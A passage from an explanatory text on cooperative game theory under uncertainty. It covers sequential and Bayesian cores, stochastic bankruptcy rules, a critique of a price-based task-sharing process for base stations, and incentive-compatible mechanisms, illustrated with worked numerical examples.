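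Exactness is not enough either. A game is exact if, for every coalition, some core division gives that coalition exactly its value. Habis and Herings construct an example with five agents and six equally likely states, all with exact games. Agents 4 and 5 always share 2 between them. If their split varied from state to state, they would leave together and agree on a constant one. But a constant split determines what the other three get in every state, and their incomes then vary. For example, if agents 4 and 5 take 1 each, each of the other three gets 1, 2 or 3 equally often. Those three would then leave together to get 2 each in every state. So no plan gives both groups the insurance they could arrange for themselves.

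Németh and Pintér (2017), in *The non-emptiness of the weak sequential core of a transferable utility game*, later found a necessary and sufficient condition, related to the balancing condition of Bondareva and Shapley. Convexity is stricter, but it often follows from the structure of a problem. Habis and Herings list several such problems, including dividing a runway's cost among airlines, ordering jobs at a machine and sharing an estate too small to pay all its creditors.

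Uncertainty about an estate's value can make familiar rules for dividing it unstable. The same problem can arise when agents have claims on a shared budget or power supply. In *Stochastic Bankruptcy Games*, three creditors claim 100, 200 and 300 from an estate that may turn out to be worth 100, 200 or 300. When everyone knows its value, all the standard rules give a division in the core. Habis and Herings find that only the constrained equal awards rule remains stable under uncertainty. This rule pays every creditor the same amount, except that none gets more than it claimed.

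| Estate | Equal awards: claims of 100, 200, 300 | Talmud rule: claims of 100, 200, 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 | 33.3, 33.3, 33.3 |
| 200 | 66.7, 66.7, 66.7 | 50, 75, 75 |
| 300 | 100, 100, 100 | 50, 100, 150 |

Under the Talmud rule, which follows an ancient Jewish legal text, the smallest creditor bears little of the risk and the largest bears a lot. Suppose the three estates are equally likely and the creditors have square-root utility. The smallest creditor could give the largest 10 when the estate is worth 100, in return for 16 when it is worth 300. Both would gain, and they could pay the remaining creditor a token amount for its agreement. The new division would be in the core whatever the estate was worth, so the Talmud rule provides less insurance than a stable agreement could.

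If the creditors feel the same about risk, they can't gain by trading their equal awards, because their incomes rise and fall together. If one of them minded risk less than the others, all three could gain by letting that one carry more of it. Using this rule also means giving up some fairness for stability, since a creditor owed 300 never gets more than one owed 100.

### How many enforceable contracts it takes

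Agents can sometimes make part of a promise enforceable, for example by tying a payment to an official weather report. In *The Strong Sequential Core for Two-period Economies*, Predtechenskiy, Herings and Peters (2001) studied how much such contracts help. Each contract specifies what it pays in each state, and the agents can trade any amount of it in period 0. If there are enough contracts to cover every good in every state, the agents can sign the whole plan in advance, and the strong sequential core is the same as the classical core.

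With fewer contracts, the strong sequential core is often empty when there is only one good in each state, such as money. Let S be the number of states and J the number of independent contracts. If J is less than S − 1, the core is empty for almost all starting incomes. If J equals S − 1, then for almost all starting incomes the core is either empty or contains only finitely many plans.

Counting free choices makes the result plausible. With n agents and a fixed total in each state, a plan involves n − 1 free choices in each of the S states, or S(n − 1) in all. The contracts let the agents control only J(n − 1) of them. With only one good, the agents have nothing to exchange once the state is known, so the final plan must be exactly what the contracts deliver. This plan must also be ex ante efficient, and the efficient plans form a family with n − 1 free choices.

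If J + 1 is less than S, these two families usually don't intersect, just as two lines in a room usually don't. If J + 1 equals S, they may intersect at isolated points, like two lines on a sheet of paper.

The strong sequential core is empty for the two agents with sun and wind because they face two states and have no contracts. One contract can be enough to make it non-empty. If it requires whichever agent has a good day to pay the other, they can set the payment at 50 and share equally. A contract that covers only sunny days doesn't help, because agent 1 would pay and get nothing back.

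The number of states grows quickly in practice. If ten customers may each place an order or not, there are 1,024 possible states. The strong sequential core will then almost certainly be empty unless the agents have at least 1,023 independent contracts, which is more than any group of small firms will write.

Stability is easier to achieve with more goods, because the agents may still need one another in period 1. Predtechenskiy and colleagues give an example with two goods, which could be the processing time and memory of two edge servers. One server has nine-tenths of both resources, and the state determines which one. Both would prefer equal shares in every state, but without contracts the richer server would keep its advantage. Suppose they can enforce a contract for processing time only, which requires the richer server to hand over eight-tenths of the total. That server then has most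 of the memory, and the other has most of the processing time. Both gain by trading to equal shares, so they will make this trade without enforcement.

Having several goods doesn't entirely remove the problem. Predtetchinski and colleagues show that the strong sequential core can be empty even when contracts can move purchasing power between all states, because a contract may require an agent to deliver more of a good than it has. Under the usual assumptions about preferences, letting agents carry debts for a short time solves this. *The Weak Sequential Core for Two-period Economies* (Predtetchinski, Herings and Perea, 2002) gives reasonable examples in which the weak sequential core is also empty.

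Generic emptiness also depends on the assumption that agents only exchange what they already own. In a one-good economy with this assumption, a coalition's income is the sum of its members' incomes, so nobody loses a joint gain by breaking a promise. Agents that share tasks usually have such a gain to lose. For example, the parcel firms can have a plan in the strong sequential core without any contract if they receive (47, 38, 5) every day. No pair can earn more than it receives on either kind of day, and no firm's income varies, so risk-averse owners have nothing to gain from a different plan that all three would have to accept. However, C's steady income is only 5, compared with the 15 it averaged before. With square-root utility, it would much rather have 5 on fair days and 25 on ordinary ones.

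## Prices for tasks that depend on the outcome

The strong sequential core is often empty when agents only exchange what they already own and cannot enforce promises about future states. Maghsudi and van der Schaar give a simple and useful price process for agents in this position, but the plan it finds offers weaker guarantees than they claim. They claim that a plan in the strong sequential core always exists and that the process finds it. Such a plan would let owners settle in advance who does what in every state, and no group would want to leave before or after learning the state.

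### Agents that want more work

The agents are devices such as small base stations that relay phone calls and do computing for nearby phones. An agent can take any fraction of a task, and moving work between agents costs nothing. Before anyone knows the state, such as whether the day is sunny or windy, the agents agree on how to divide each task in each state. Once they know the state, they carry out only the part of the agreement for that state. Computing on a sunny day therefore counts as a different task from computing on a windy day.

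An agent's efficiency at a task in a given state is a positive number ρ. If it does an amount x of the task, its utility is

$$u(x) = \rho\left(1 - e^{-x/\rho}\right).$$

With ρ = 1, one unit of work is worth 0.632 and two units are worth 0.865. With ρ = 0.5, one unit is worth 0.432. The first small piece of work is worth about the same to every agent, but the value of each additional piece falls more slowly for an efficient agent. An agent's utility in a state is the sum of the values of its tasks. Each agent weights the states by its own beliefs about how likely they are, and these beliefs may differ between agents.

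In this model, base stations always benefit from more work because users pay them for the service they get. More work would make a parcel firm with more parcels than vans worse off.

### Replacing random loads with sure ones

Each agent starts with some load of every task, but it doesn't know in advance how large the loads will be. Maghsudi and van der Schaar assume that they follow exponential distributions, in which small loads are common and large ones rare. The agents therefore agree on shares of each task's total load, and judge a random amount of work X by its certainty equivalent:

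$$d(X) = -\rho \ln \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-X/\rho}\right].$$

This is the sure amount of work that gives the same expected utility as X. If an agent's load averages 1 and ρ is 1, the certainty equivalent is ln 2, or about 0.69. If ρ is 0.1, it is about 0.24. So ρ measures tolerance for risk as well as efficiency, and the formula makes inefficient agents the most cautious.

For a share r of a total made up of independent exponential loads with averages $1/\lambda_j$, the certainty equivalent becomes

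$$d = \rho \sum_j \ln\left(1 + \frac{r}{\rho\lambda_j}\right).$$

Two agents with ρ = 1 and average loads of 1 can each raise their certainty equivalent from 0.69 to 0.81 by pooling their loads and taking half each. Neither does more work on average, but a large load for one often coincides with a small load for the other.

### How the prices adjust

The agents trade work at prices, one for each task in each state. The prices are only for accounting, and no money changes hands. In each state, an agent can afford any bundle of work that costs no more than its own load:

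$$\sum_m p_m x_m \;\le\; \sum_m p_m q_m,$$

where $q_m$ is its load of task m and $x_m$ the amount it wants to do. With random loads, the agents use shares and certainty equivalents in this budget instead.

Suppose two agents have ρ = 1 for both transmission and computing, and their loads are known. Agent 1 has 1.8 units of transmission and 0.2 of computing, and agent 2 has the reverse. The opening prices are 1 for transmission and 2 for computing:

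| | Transmission | Computing |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 1 | 2 |
| Agent 1 wants | 1.20 | 0.50 |
| Agent 2 wants | 1.73 | 1.04 |
| Total demand | 2.92 | 1.54 |
| Available | 2 | 2 |
| Excess demand | 0.92 | −0.46 |

Transmission is too cheap and computing too expensive. The price rule corrects both in proportion to the excess demand z:

$$p(t+1) = p(t) + \alpha\, z(p(t)).$$

With α = 0.1, the next prices are about 1.09 and 1.95. The agents then announce new demands, and this repeats until the two prices are equal. At that point each agent wants one unit of each task, so total demand equals supply. Each agent's utility rises from 1.016 to 1.264.

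A coordinator can announce the prices and collect the demands. Maghsudi and van der Schaar also describe a version without a coordinator, in which every agent knows the opening prices and α, broadcasts its demands, and calculates the next prices from the demands it receives. Over a radio channel, one broadcast reaches everyone, so the agents don't need to send messages in pairs. However, each agent must receive every message correctly, or the agents will soon be working with different prices. They also need a common rule for when to stop.

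Each agent solves a fairly easy optimisation problem in each state, and nobody has to value a coalition. The work of adding up demands grows only in proportion to the number of agents. This is a great advantage over methods in which twenty agents must value a million coalitions. However, every state needs its own set of prices, and the number of states can still become unmanageable.

The process relies on agents taking the prices as given and announcing their true demands. With two agents, each is half the market and may improve its terms by misstating its demand. Maghsudi and van der Schaar don't treat demand as private information, and their method doesn't check whether the announcements are honest.

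The approach also relies on the tasks being desirable. The paper suggests that costs can be modelled as negative utility, but an agent that dislikes work can stay within its budget by taking no tasks. If every agent does that, the tasks don't get done. For parcel firms, the budget would have to require each firm to do a minimum amount of work, which would be a different model and need different proofs.

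### Whether the prices settle

Maghsudi and van der Schaar prove convergence using the gross substitutes property, which means that when the price of one task rises, demand for all the others rises. Under this property, there is only one set of equilibrium prices, apart from scaling them all up or down together, and the price rule converges to them from any starting point if α is small enough.

Utility that is concave and adds up across tasks does not guarantee the property, although they treat it as sufficient. *Recent Advances on Uniqueness of Competitive Equilibrium* (Toda and Walsh, 2024) describes an economy with two agents and two goods where utility has both features but there are three equilibria. The agents start with identical amounts of each good and have quadratic utility. Their preferences mirror each other, with one putting a weight of 0.1 on the first good and the other 0.9.

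The property is guaranteed if relative risk aversion also never exceeds 1. Relative risk aversion is the percentage by which the value of a little more work falls when the amount of work rises by one percent. For the utility function used here, it is x/ρ, so the guarantee no longer holds once an agent does more than ρ of a task.

The property can then fail. For example, an agent with ρ = 1 for both tasks and loads of 3.9 units of transmission and 0.1 of computing wants 2 units of each at equal prices. If the price of computing rises by half, the agent wants less of both tasks, 1.46 units of computing and 1.86 of transmission. This is because it trades away transmission to get computing, so the higher price makes it poorer.

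The prices may still settle in such cases, since the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Toda and Walsh also report that equilibrium is unique for exponential utility when each agent has the same risk tolerance for every good. That would require each agent to have one value of ρ for all its tasks, but the model lets ρ vary from task to task. Even if the equilibrium is unique, the price rule may not reach it when there are several tasks.

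There is a way to repair the proof. The agents could maximise the sum of their certainty equivalents, rather than the sum of the utilities that these amounts give. With exponential loads, relative risk aversion in an agent's share is then an average of terms of the form

$$\frac{r/\rho}{\lambda_j + r/\rho},$$

which are always below 1, so the guarantee applies. Maghsudi and van der Schaar treat the two goals as equivalent at one point in their proof. They are equivalent for a single task but not for several, so the repair changes what the agents want.

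### Two base stations and four devices

In the first simulation, two base stations divide transmission and computing. Station 2 has fewer solar cells than station 1 but also has a few wind turbines, so which station has energy for computing depends on the weather. All loads average 1.

| Efficiency ρ | Station 1 | Station 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Transmission, any weather | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Computing, sunny | 0.9 | 0.4 |
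| Computing, windy | 0.1 | 0.6 |

Station 1 took a large share of the transmission in both kinds of weather. It also did most of the computing when it was sunny, while station 2 did most of it when it was windy. Maghsudi and van der Schaar conclude that the stations are unlikely to abandon the plan once they know the weather, because the work suits their equipment. But this doesn't show that they would stay, because a station compares its part in the plan with what it could have by keeping its own load.

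The second simulation had four devices, three tasks and three states, and therefore nine prices. The efficiencies were random, and device 1 had the largest average load and device 4 the smallest. With α = 0.01, excess demand fell to 0.01 in all nine markets within 60 rounds. This counts as clearing because the price rule reaches exact balance only in the limit. About one percent of a task may then be unclaimed or claimed twice, so the devices need a rule for dividing the remainder. In the broadcast version, 60 rounds would take 240 messages, each containing nine demands.

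In the simulation, more efficient devices generally received more work. Each device's share of total utility was nearly the same whether the loads were random or known. Maghsudi and van der Schaar take this to show that certainty equivalents almost eliminate the effect of random loads. However, shares can stay the same while everyone becomes worse off. For example, two identical agents working alone with ρ = 1 each get 0.632 from a known load of 1 and 0.5 from a random load that averages 1, but each has half the total in both cases.

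### Why no group gains within a state

Once the agents know the state, equilibrium prices protect the plan against every coalition, provided the loads are also known. Suppose that some coalition C could divide its own loads so that every member did better than under the plan. Call the new bundles $y_n$. Member n could not have afforded $y_n$ at the equilibrium prices, because otherwise it would have chosen it. So $y_n$ costs more than the member's own load $q_n$, and adding up over the coalition gives

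$$p \cdot \sum_{n \in C} y_n \;>\; p \cdot \sum_{n \in C} q_n.$$

But the coalition has only its own loads to divide, so its new bundles can't cost more than those loads. The two statements contradict each other, so no such coalition exists.

In the example with 1.8 and 0.2 units, each agent gets 1.264 under the plan and 1.016 if it leaves. The same argument works for a hundred agents without checking any coalition. It closely resembles the argument for linear production games, where resource prices ensured that no group could earn more on its own than it received.

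### One budget or one for each state

The strong sequential core also requires that no coalition can improve on the plan before the state is known, even with promises that its members would later break. Maghsudi and van der Schaar prove this part with a different budget from the one in their model. In this proof, an agent has a single budget for all states, so it can take on extra work on windy days by giving up work on sunny days. To prove stability within a state, they use a separate budget for each state. Each half of the argument is sound for known loads, but the two halves generally describe different plans.

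A case with one task and two states shows the difference. Two agents each have a known load of 1 in both states, and ρ is 1 throughout. Agent 1 believes the states have probabilities 0.2 and 0.8, and agent 2 believes the reverse.

| Plan | Agent 1's work in states 1 and 2 | Agent 2's work in states 1 and 2 | Expected utility of each | Would both keep it ex post? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices with a budget in each state | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0.632 | Yes |
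| Swap of half a unit | 0.5, 1.5 | 1.5, 0.5 | 0.700 | No |
| Prices with one budget | 0.31, 1.69 | 1.69, 0.31 | 0.706 | No |

With a separate budget in each state, the agents can't trade, because there is only one task and nothing to exchange it for. This outcome fails the ex ante test, because both agents would prefer to swap half a unit across the states. But if state 1 occurs, the swap requires agent 1 to hand over half of its load, which would lower its utility from 0.632 to 0.393, so it keeps the load. Agent 2 does the same in state 2. The plan from a single budget involves an even larger swap and fails for the same reason.

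As with sun and wind, the only plan both agents would keep is the one without trade. Both prefer the swap to that plan, so the strong sequential core is empty.

When agents have a separate budget in each state, they can't move purchasing power between states. Each agent does the best it can in each one, so its beliefs about the weather don't affect the plan. The agents don't need to agree on a forecast, or even have one. The separate budgets also prevent the plan from insuring anyone against the weather.

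The proof with the two budgets is in the 2018 preprint. Setareh Maghsudi's page on dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, also lists a 2018 conference paper and a 2019 version in *IEEE Transactions on Cognitive Communications and Networking*. A revised proof in the journal version could correct the argument, but the claim would still be false for cases like this one.

### What random loads change

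The example uses known loads, but the model assumes random ones. Random loads make some promises easier to keep, because an agent that leaves also loses the benefit of pooling.

Suppose both loads are exponential with an average of 1 in each state, and keep the rest of the example the same. An agent working alone has an expected utility of 0.5 in each state. By symmetry, the price plan gives each agent half of the pooled load, which raises its expected utility to 0.556. Once the state is known, but before the loads arrive, an agent will stay if its share of the pooled load is at least about 41.4%.

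The agents can use this slack. If agent 1 takes 42% in state 1 and 58% in state 2, and agent 2 takes the rest, each expects 0.580. Both prefer this split to the price plan, and neither would break it after learning the state. So the price plan is not even in the weak sequential core, where only departures that would last count as objections.

The strong sequential core is still empty. To capture all the gains from their different beliefs while being treated alike, the agents would need shares of about 16% and 84%. In the state where an agent gets 16%, its expected utility would be only 0.256, and it would leave. Any plan that both agents would keep has shares between 41.4% and 58.6%, and a larger swap would always improve on it ex ante.

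Random loads also weaken the argument about coalitions within a state. In the proof, a coalition's resources are the sum of its members' certainty equivalents when each works alone. But a coalition that leaves can pool its risks too, so its resources are greater than this sum.

Suppose three agents share one task, and each has a random load averaging 1. Agents 1 and 2 are very averse to risk (ρ = 0.2), and agent 3 is much less so (ρ = 2). Agents 1 and 2 therefore put a low value on their own loads, and each can buy only 23.5% of the total with its budget. Agent 3 gets 53%.

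| Arrangement | Certainty equivalent for agent 1, and for agent 2 |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 0.36 |
| Price plan for all three | 0.47 |
| Agents 1 and 2 share equally without agent 3 | 0.50 |

Agents 1 and 2 gain by leaving together, though neither would gain by leaving alone. The price plan is therefore outside the core of this state's game under the definition of a coalition's value that Maghsudi and van der Schaar use. The more the agents differ in ρ, the more room there is for this kind of departure.

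An agent might also leave at a third point, after its load has arrived. When two identical agents have agreed to share one task equally, one of them almost always has the larger load, and that agent would do better to keep its load. Certainty equivalents describe how an agent values a load it hasn't seen yet. Once the loads have arrived, the agents need another reason to keep the agreement, such as the prospect of sharing again tomorrow.

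### What the coalition test searched

Maghsudi and van der Schaar also tested stability directly in the case with four devices. For every coalition, they plotted the highest reward each member could achieve, divided by what it received under the price plan. They found that no coalition could gain by leaving, either before the state was known or in any of the three states. For the grand coalition, every device's ratio was exactly 1.

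That last figure shows that the test didn't cover all the ways of dividing the work. If the grand coalition gave every task to device 1, that device would get far more than under the plan, and its ratio would be well above 1. The test most likely ran the same price process inside each coalition. For the grand coalition, this would reproduce the plan and automatically give a ratio of 1.

A full search would have had to include swaps across states. Device 4 thought state 1 was nine times as likely as device 1 did (0.9 against 0.1). Device 1 thought state 3 was twelve times as likely as device 4 did (0.6 against 0.05), so both would almost certainly have gained if device 4 had taken more work in state 1 and device 1 more in state 3. The test therefore doesn't support the claim about the strong sequential core, though it suggests that groups wouldn't gain by leaving and then running the price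 process among themselves.

### Stable does not mean the highest total utility

Maghsudi and van der Schaar claim that the price plan also maximises the sum of the agents' utilities. A case with one task and one state is enough to test this. In this case, agent 1 has a known load of 0.5 and agent 2 has a known load of 1.5, with ρ = 1 for both.

| | Agent 1's utility | Agent 2's utility | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
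| Price plan (no trade) | 0.393 | 0.777 | 1.170 |
| Equal split | 0.632 | 0.632 | 1.264 |

The price plan is Pareto-efficient, meaning that no other division makes one agent better off without making another worse off. They argue that because the equilibrium is unique, only one plan is Pareto-efficient, so it must also have the highest total. But the equilibrium is unique only for the loads the agents start with. Here every division of the two units is Pareto-efficient, including the equal split.

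Agent 2 would refuse the equal split, because it can get 0.777 by keeping its own load. With transferable utility, agent 1 could pay agent 2 for the extra work and both would gain. In this model the agents can offer only work, so they have to give up some total utility to keep the plan stable.

In the simulation with four devices, the price plan had a higher total expected utility than three simpler methods: assigning each task to a single device by matching, dividing the tasks at random, and dividing them equally. This is good evidence that prices make better use of efficient devices than these methods do. However, none of the three was designed to find the highest possible total, so the comparison does not show how far the price plan was from it.

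### The guarantees that remain

If the loads are known and the prices settle, no group gains by leaving once it knows the state, and no agent does worse in any state than it would by keeping its own work. Habis and Herings prove that when there is a budget in each state, equilibrium plans are always in the two-stage core and the segregated core. They take this as a sign that both concepts are too permissive, since such plans can often be improved on.

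The price plan still gives agents with different owners a safe starting point, which they can find without valuing any coalitions. They could then look for swaps across states that are small enough that everyone would keep to them, such as the one between 42% and 58%. Maghsudi and van der Schaar don't include this step, and it would require the agents to compare their beliefs and work out how much each could gain by leaving.

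More of the original claim would hold if contracts were enforceable. With a contract for every task in every state, the strong sequential core is the same as the classical core, and the agents can use a single budget and deliver what they promised. For known loads, the resulting plan is in that core. In the example with opposite beliefs, each agent would get its 0.706. However, the four devices would need nine contracts and someone to enforce them, and the method was meant to work without an enforcer.

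## Agents that know different things

The price process works only if agents announce their true demands, and the core assumes that every group knows what it could earn on its own. But agents may misjudge a partner they have never worked with, and such mistakes change which groups think they would gain by leaving. Agents can also hide what a job costs them, so they have a reason to lie about it, and rules that make honesty more profitable than lying usually need someone to fund them.

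### Beliefs about partners

*Sequentially optimal repeated coalition formation under uncertainty* (Chalkiadakis and Boutilier, 2010) uses the example of a carpenter looking for an electrician. Each agent has a type, which describes its ability and is known only to that agent. The carpenter is good at her job but unsure how good the electrician is. They can try an ambitious project worth 1,000 or a moderate one worth 500, and a failed project earns nothing.

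| Electrician's type | Carpenter's belief | Ambitious project succeeds | Moderate project succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| Medium | 30% | 40% | 80% |
| Bad | 20% | 10% | 70% |

Given these beliefs, the ambitious project is worth 540 on average and the moderate one 415. If the carpenter could find out the electrician's type first, she would choose the moderate project whenever the electrician was bad, and the average would rise to 590.

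Since nobody knows what a project will earn, the agents agree on percentage shares. They must also agree on which project to do, and they may prefer different ones. Suppose they share equally, and the electrician is bad but knows that the carpenter is good. The electrician expects 175 from the moderate project and 50 from the ambitious one, while the carpenter expects 207.50 and 270. But if the electrician argues for the moderate project, the carpenter might infer that the electrician is bad.

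An agreement sets the teams, the shares and what each team will do. It is in the weak Bayesian core if no group can find shares and an action that every member expects, based on its own beliefs, to make it strictly better off. The strong Bayesian core excludes an agreement if even a single agent expects to gain by forming a new group and believes that the other members would do at least as well there as they do now.

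If there is only one possible action, the weak core's test for a group C is short. Let $V_i(C)$ be what agent $i$ believes the group would earn, and $x_i$ what it expects to get now. Agent $i$ will leave only for a share above $x_i / V_i(C)$, so the group can leave only if

$$\sum_{i \in C} \frac{x_i}{V_i(C)} < 1.$$

Under the equal split, each parcel firm gets 30. If A and B both know that they could make 70 as a pair, each needs about 43% of that to match its 30, so they leave. If A thinks they would make only 50, it wants 60%, while B still needs 43%, so no split satisfies both. The equal split is then in the weak Bayesian core, although A and B would gain by leaving. Overconfidence can instead make firms leave a stable split. If A and B both believed they could make 100, they would abandon the stable split (42, 33, 15), and their joint income would fall from 75 to 70.

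Chalkiadakis, Markakis and Boutilier (2007), in *Coalition Formation under Uncertainty*, connect this core to bargaining between self-interested agents. If the Bayesian core is non-empty in the game and in each of its subgames, some bargaining equilibrium produces an agreement in the core. Conversely, any bargaining equilibrium with certain properties produces such an agreement. So agents could reach the Bayesian core without anyone imposing it, but Chalkiadakis and Boutilier consider it practically infeasible to compute a full equilibrium, because there are too many possible beliefs and strategies.

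They tested simpler methods on simulated agents that formed software companies 500 times in a row. The agents knew one another's roles, such as programmer or designer, but not how good the others were. After each project, an agent saw only its own team's result and updated its beliefs about its teammates. Some groups started with no idea how good the others were, and others started misinformed, putting 70% probability on wrong types for each partner. The table gives average earnings over the last 50 projects, as a percentage of what fully informed agents earned.

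| How agents valued a team | 5 agents, no idea | 5 agents, misinformed | 10 agents, no idea | 10 agents, misinformed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected earnings plus the value of what they might learn | 50% | 46% | 77% | 74% |
| Earnings if each partner had its most likely type | 92% | 41% | 70% | 55% |
| Expected earnings from this project only | 28% | 35% | 62% | 58% |

The method that counted the value of learning gave the best results in three of the four cases, but it didn't lead to stable teams. With five agents, none of its 30 runs from either starting point settled in the Bayesian core. The method that assumed the most likely types settled there in 27 of 30 runs when the agents started uninformed, and in none when they started misinformed. With ten agents, the core was empty.

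The agents also learned little about one another. In one test with ten agents, only 8 of their 90 final beliefs about one another gave the true type a probability above one half. Chalkiadakis and Boutilier point out that agents in a stable arrangement have little interest in trying other partners. A mistaken belief can therefore keep an agreement stable for a long time, because nobody does anything that would correct it.

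### What members of a group can tell one another

The simulated agents never lied, but real agents often have reason to exaggerate their abilities. A group considering leaving must decide which of its members' claims to believe. This problem arises at the interim stage, when each agent knows its own type but not the others'. In *Bayesian Coalitional Games*, Ieong and Shoham define a core for this stage and for the ex ante and ex post stages. They show that, for risk-neutral agents, one can check whether each core is empty by solving a set of linear inequalities.

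Robert Wilson proposed two interim cores in 1978, both described in Forges and Serrano's survey, *Cooperative Games with Incomplete Information* (2011). In the coarse core, a group can leave only on the basis of facts that are common knowledge among its members. In the fine core, the members can pool their private information however they like. The fine core allows more objections, so it is smaller. Wilson proved that the coarse core is non-empty in his model and found cases where the fine core is empty.

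Dutta and Vohra (2003), in *Incomplete Information, Credibility and the Core*, argue that both definitions can give unreasonable answers. One of their examples, an auction, could be about a free slot on a server. Firm 1 values the slot at 10 or 5, firm 2 values it at 6 or 1, and all four combinations are equally likely. The owner has no use for the slot. One possible agreement gives them these gains:

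| Values of firms 1 and 2 | Firm 1 | Firm 2 | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 6 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| 10 and 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| 5 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

When firm 1 values the slot at 10, it expects to gain 4.5. If it instead offered the owner 5.1 and left out firm 2, it would gain 4.9 and the owner would get 0.1 more than before. This threat doesn't count under the coarse core because the owner doesn't know firm 1's value. But a firm that valued the slot at 5 would never offer 5.1, so the owner can safely believe that firm 1 values it at 10.

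The fine core has the opposite flaw. Suppose firm 1 is the only customer, its value is equally likely to be 10 or 4, and the owner always charges 10. The fine core excludes this agreement because the slot stays empty when the value is 4, although both would gain from a sale at 2. But firm 1 would also claim a value of 4 when the true value was 10, so the owner has no reason to believe the claim. Always charging 4 would reduce the owner's average income from 5 to 4.

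Dutta and Vohra's credible core lies between the two. Under it, a group can act on a claim only if the new deal would attract agents for whom the claim is true and nobody else. Forges and Serrano describe a later version in which a mediator collects private reports, proposes a departure and asks each member separately whether it accepts. This allows subtler objections, but a group that wants to leave then has its own coordinator.

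### Agreements that give nobody a reason to lie

An agreement is incentive compatible if no agent expects to gain by misreporting its type while the others are honest. In 1999, Rajiv Vohra added this condition to the coarse core, both for the agreement and for any deal a departing group might make. Dutta and Vohra list cases in which this incentive-compatible core is non-empty, such as when there are only two agents, or when the others can work out each agent's information by pooling their own and so detect a lie. With three agents, it can be empty even when their preferences are well behaved. Forges and Serrano call this a real challenge to core theory, because this core contains the interim cores that allow information to spread and also require honesty, so they are empty whenever it is.

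Keeping agents honest can mean wasting value. *The Ex Ante Incentive Compatible Core in the Absence of Wealth Effects* (Forges, Mertens and Vohra, 2002) gives an example that could describe two firms sharing an hour of server time without payments. The hour is worth 2 to a firm with urgent work and 1 to a firm without. Both firms have urgent work one time in seven. The rest of the time only one does, and it is equally likely to be either firm.

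Giving the hour to an urgent firm would always produce 2. But if two urgent firms split the hour, a firm without urgent work could claim to be urgent and get half. If the firms instead agree to waste the hour whenever both claim to be urgent, a firm without urgent work gains nothing by lying, because it knows the other is urgent. The average total is then 12/7, or about 1.71. No rule that always uses the whole hour and gives firms no reason to lie can average more than 11/7, or about 1.57. But when both firms are urgent, they would rather split the hour than waste it, so someone has to hold them to the rule.

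Payments make it easier to get agents to report honestly. Forges and colleagues prove that when agents make their agreement ex ante and can pay one another, the incentive-compatible core is non-empty for almost all starting endowments. They also give an example in which the core is empty, even though the full group may use lotteries and throw goods away and smaller groups may do neither.

### Who pays for honesty

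Suppose two agents can do a job at costs of 3 and 5, and each knows only its own cost. A second-price rule gives the job to the agent that reports the lower cost and pays it the amount the other reported. The first agent therefore gets 5. It can't raise this payment by claiming a cost of 4, and it would lose the job by claiming more than 5, so it has no reason to lie.

A customer known to value the job at 10 can pay the 5 and still gain 5. This outcome is in the core, as it would be at any other price between 3 and 5. Below 3 the first agent would refuse the job, and above 5 the customer would go to the second. But 5 is the only price in this range at which the first agent loses nothing by reporting its cost honestly. A lower price would either depend on the agent's own report or sometimes lead it to refuse a job that it could do more cheaply than the other.

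If the customer's value is also private, the price it pays must likewise give it no reason to understate that value. That price is the lowest value it could have reported and still had the job done, which is 3. The agent gets 5 and the customer pays 3, so someone else must provide 2. This shortfall equals the width of the range of stable prices, because each side must get its best stable price to have no reason to misreport.

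The agents could also try to provide the money themselves. Suppose the job is to repair a charger they share, and each contributes half of the payment of 5. The second agent pays 2.50, but it could have paid only 1.55 by reporting a cost of 3.10. A fixed contribution of 2.50 each would remove this incentive to misreport, but it would cover the payment only when the higher cost was 5 or less. With costs of 3 and 8, the payment would be 8 and the agents would be 3 short.

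Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that this difficulty can arise even between one buyer and one seller. Without outside money, the two can't, in general, report honestly, participate voluntarily and make every worthwhile trade all at once. Manisterski and colleagues' impossibility result for groups with private costs has the same cause.

The second-price rule also does not protect the customer from agents who lie together, even though no single agent can gain by lying. If the second agent reports a cost of 9, the customer pays 9, overpaying by 80%, and the two agents have an extra 4 to share.

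When agents can't pay one another, whether honesty is possible depends on the core. Tayfun Sönmez proved this in 1999 for a broad class of problems in which agents trade indivisible things or form partnerships. Suppose a rule is efficient, never leaves an agent worse off than it would be alone, and never lets an agent gain by lying. Then whenever the core is non-empty, the rule chooses an outcome in the core, and every agent is indifferent between all the core outcomes. So no such rule exists if some agent prefers one core outcome to another.

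A rule that always picks a stable pairing can reward lying. Suppose two carriers and two shippers must pair up. Carrier 1 prefers shipper 1 and carrier 2 prefers shipper 2, but shipper 1 prefers carrier 2 and shipper 2 prefers carrier 1. Two pairings are stable, one giving both carriers their first choice and the other giving both shippers theirs. If the rule picks the carriers' preferred pairing, shipper 1 can falsely claim that it would rather work alone than with carrier 1. Only the shippers' preferred pairing is stable under that claim, so the rule must pick it, and shipper 1 gets its first choice.

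This difficulty doesn't arise when agents each own one time slot and want to swap. If each agent ranks the slots strictly, the core contains a single outcome, and no agent can gain by lying under a rule that selects it.

### Agents that may fail

An agent may also hide how likely it is to fail. If a customer offers a fixed reward for success and trying costs nothing, every agent will claim it is certain to succeed. *Fault tolerant mechanism design* (Porter, Ronen and colleagues, 2008) solves this by making the payment depend on whether the agent completes the task.

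Suppose a task is worth 10. Agent 1 has a cost of 3 and succeeds 60% of the time, so it would add 10 × 0.6 − 3 = 3 on average. Agent 2 has a cost of 5 and succeeds 90% of the time, so it would add 4, which makes it the better choice despite its higher cost. A contract can give both agents a reason to report truthfully by paying the chosen one the value it actually produces, minus what the other would have added on average. Agent 2 then receives 7 if it succeeds and pays 3 if it fails, for an average of 6, which is 1 more than its cost.

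If agent 1 claimed a 95% chance of success, it would win the job. But it would receive 6 if it succeeded and pay 4 if it failed. With its true chance of 60%, it would lose 1 on average.

Porter and colleagues' mechanisms have a centre, which assigns the tasks and pays for them. They ask for four properties: honesty is each agent's best policy whatever the others report, honest agents expect no loss, the assignment has the highest expected total value, and the centre expects no loss. With at least two agents and two tasks, the results are:

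| Tasks | What is possible |
|---|---|
| Values add up and tasks are independent | All four properties |
| The value of a task depends on which others are completed | The first three, but not all four |
| Tasks depend on one another, but their values add up | Not all four |
| Both complications | Not even the first three |

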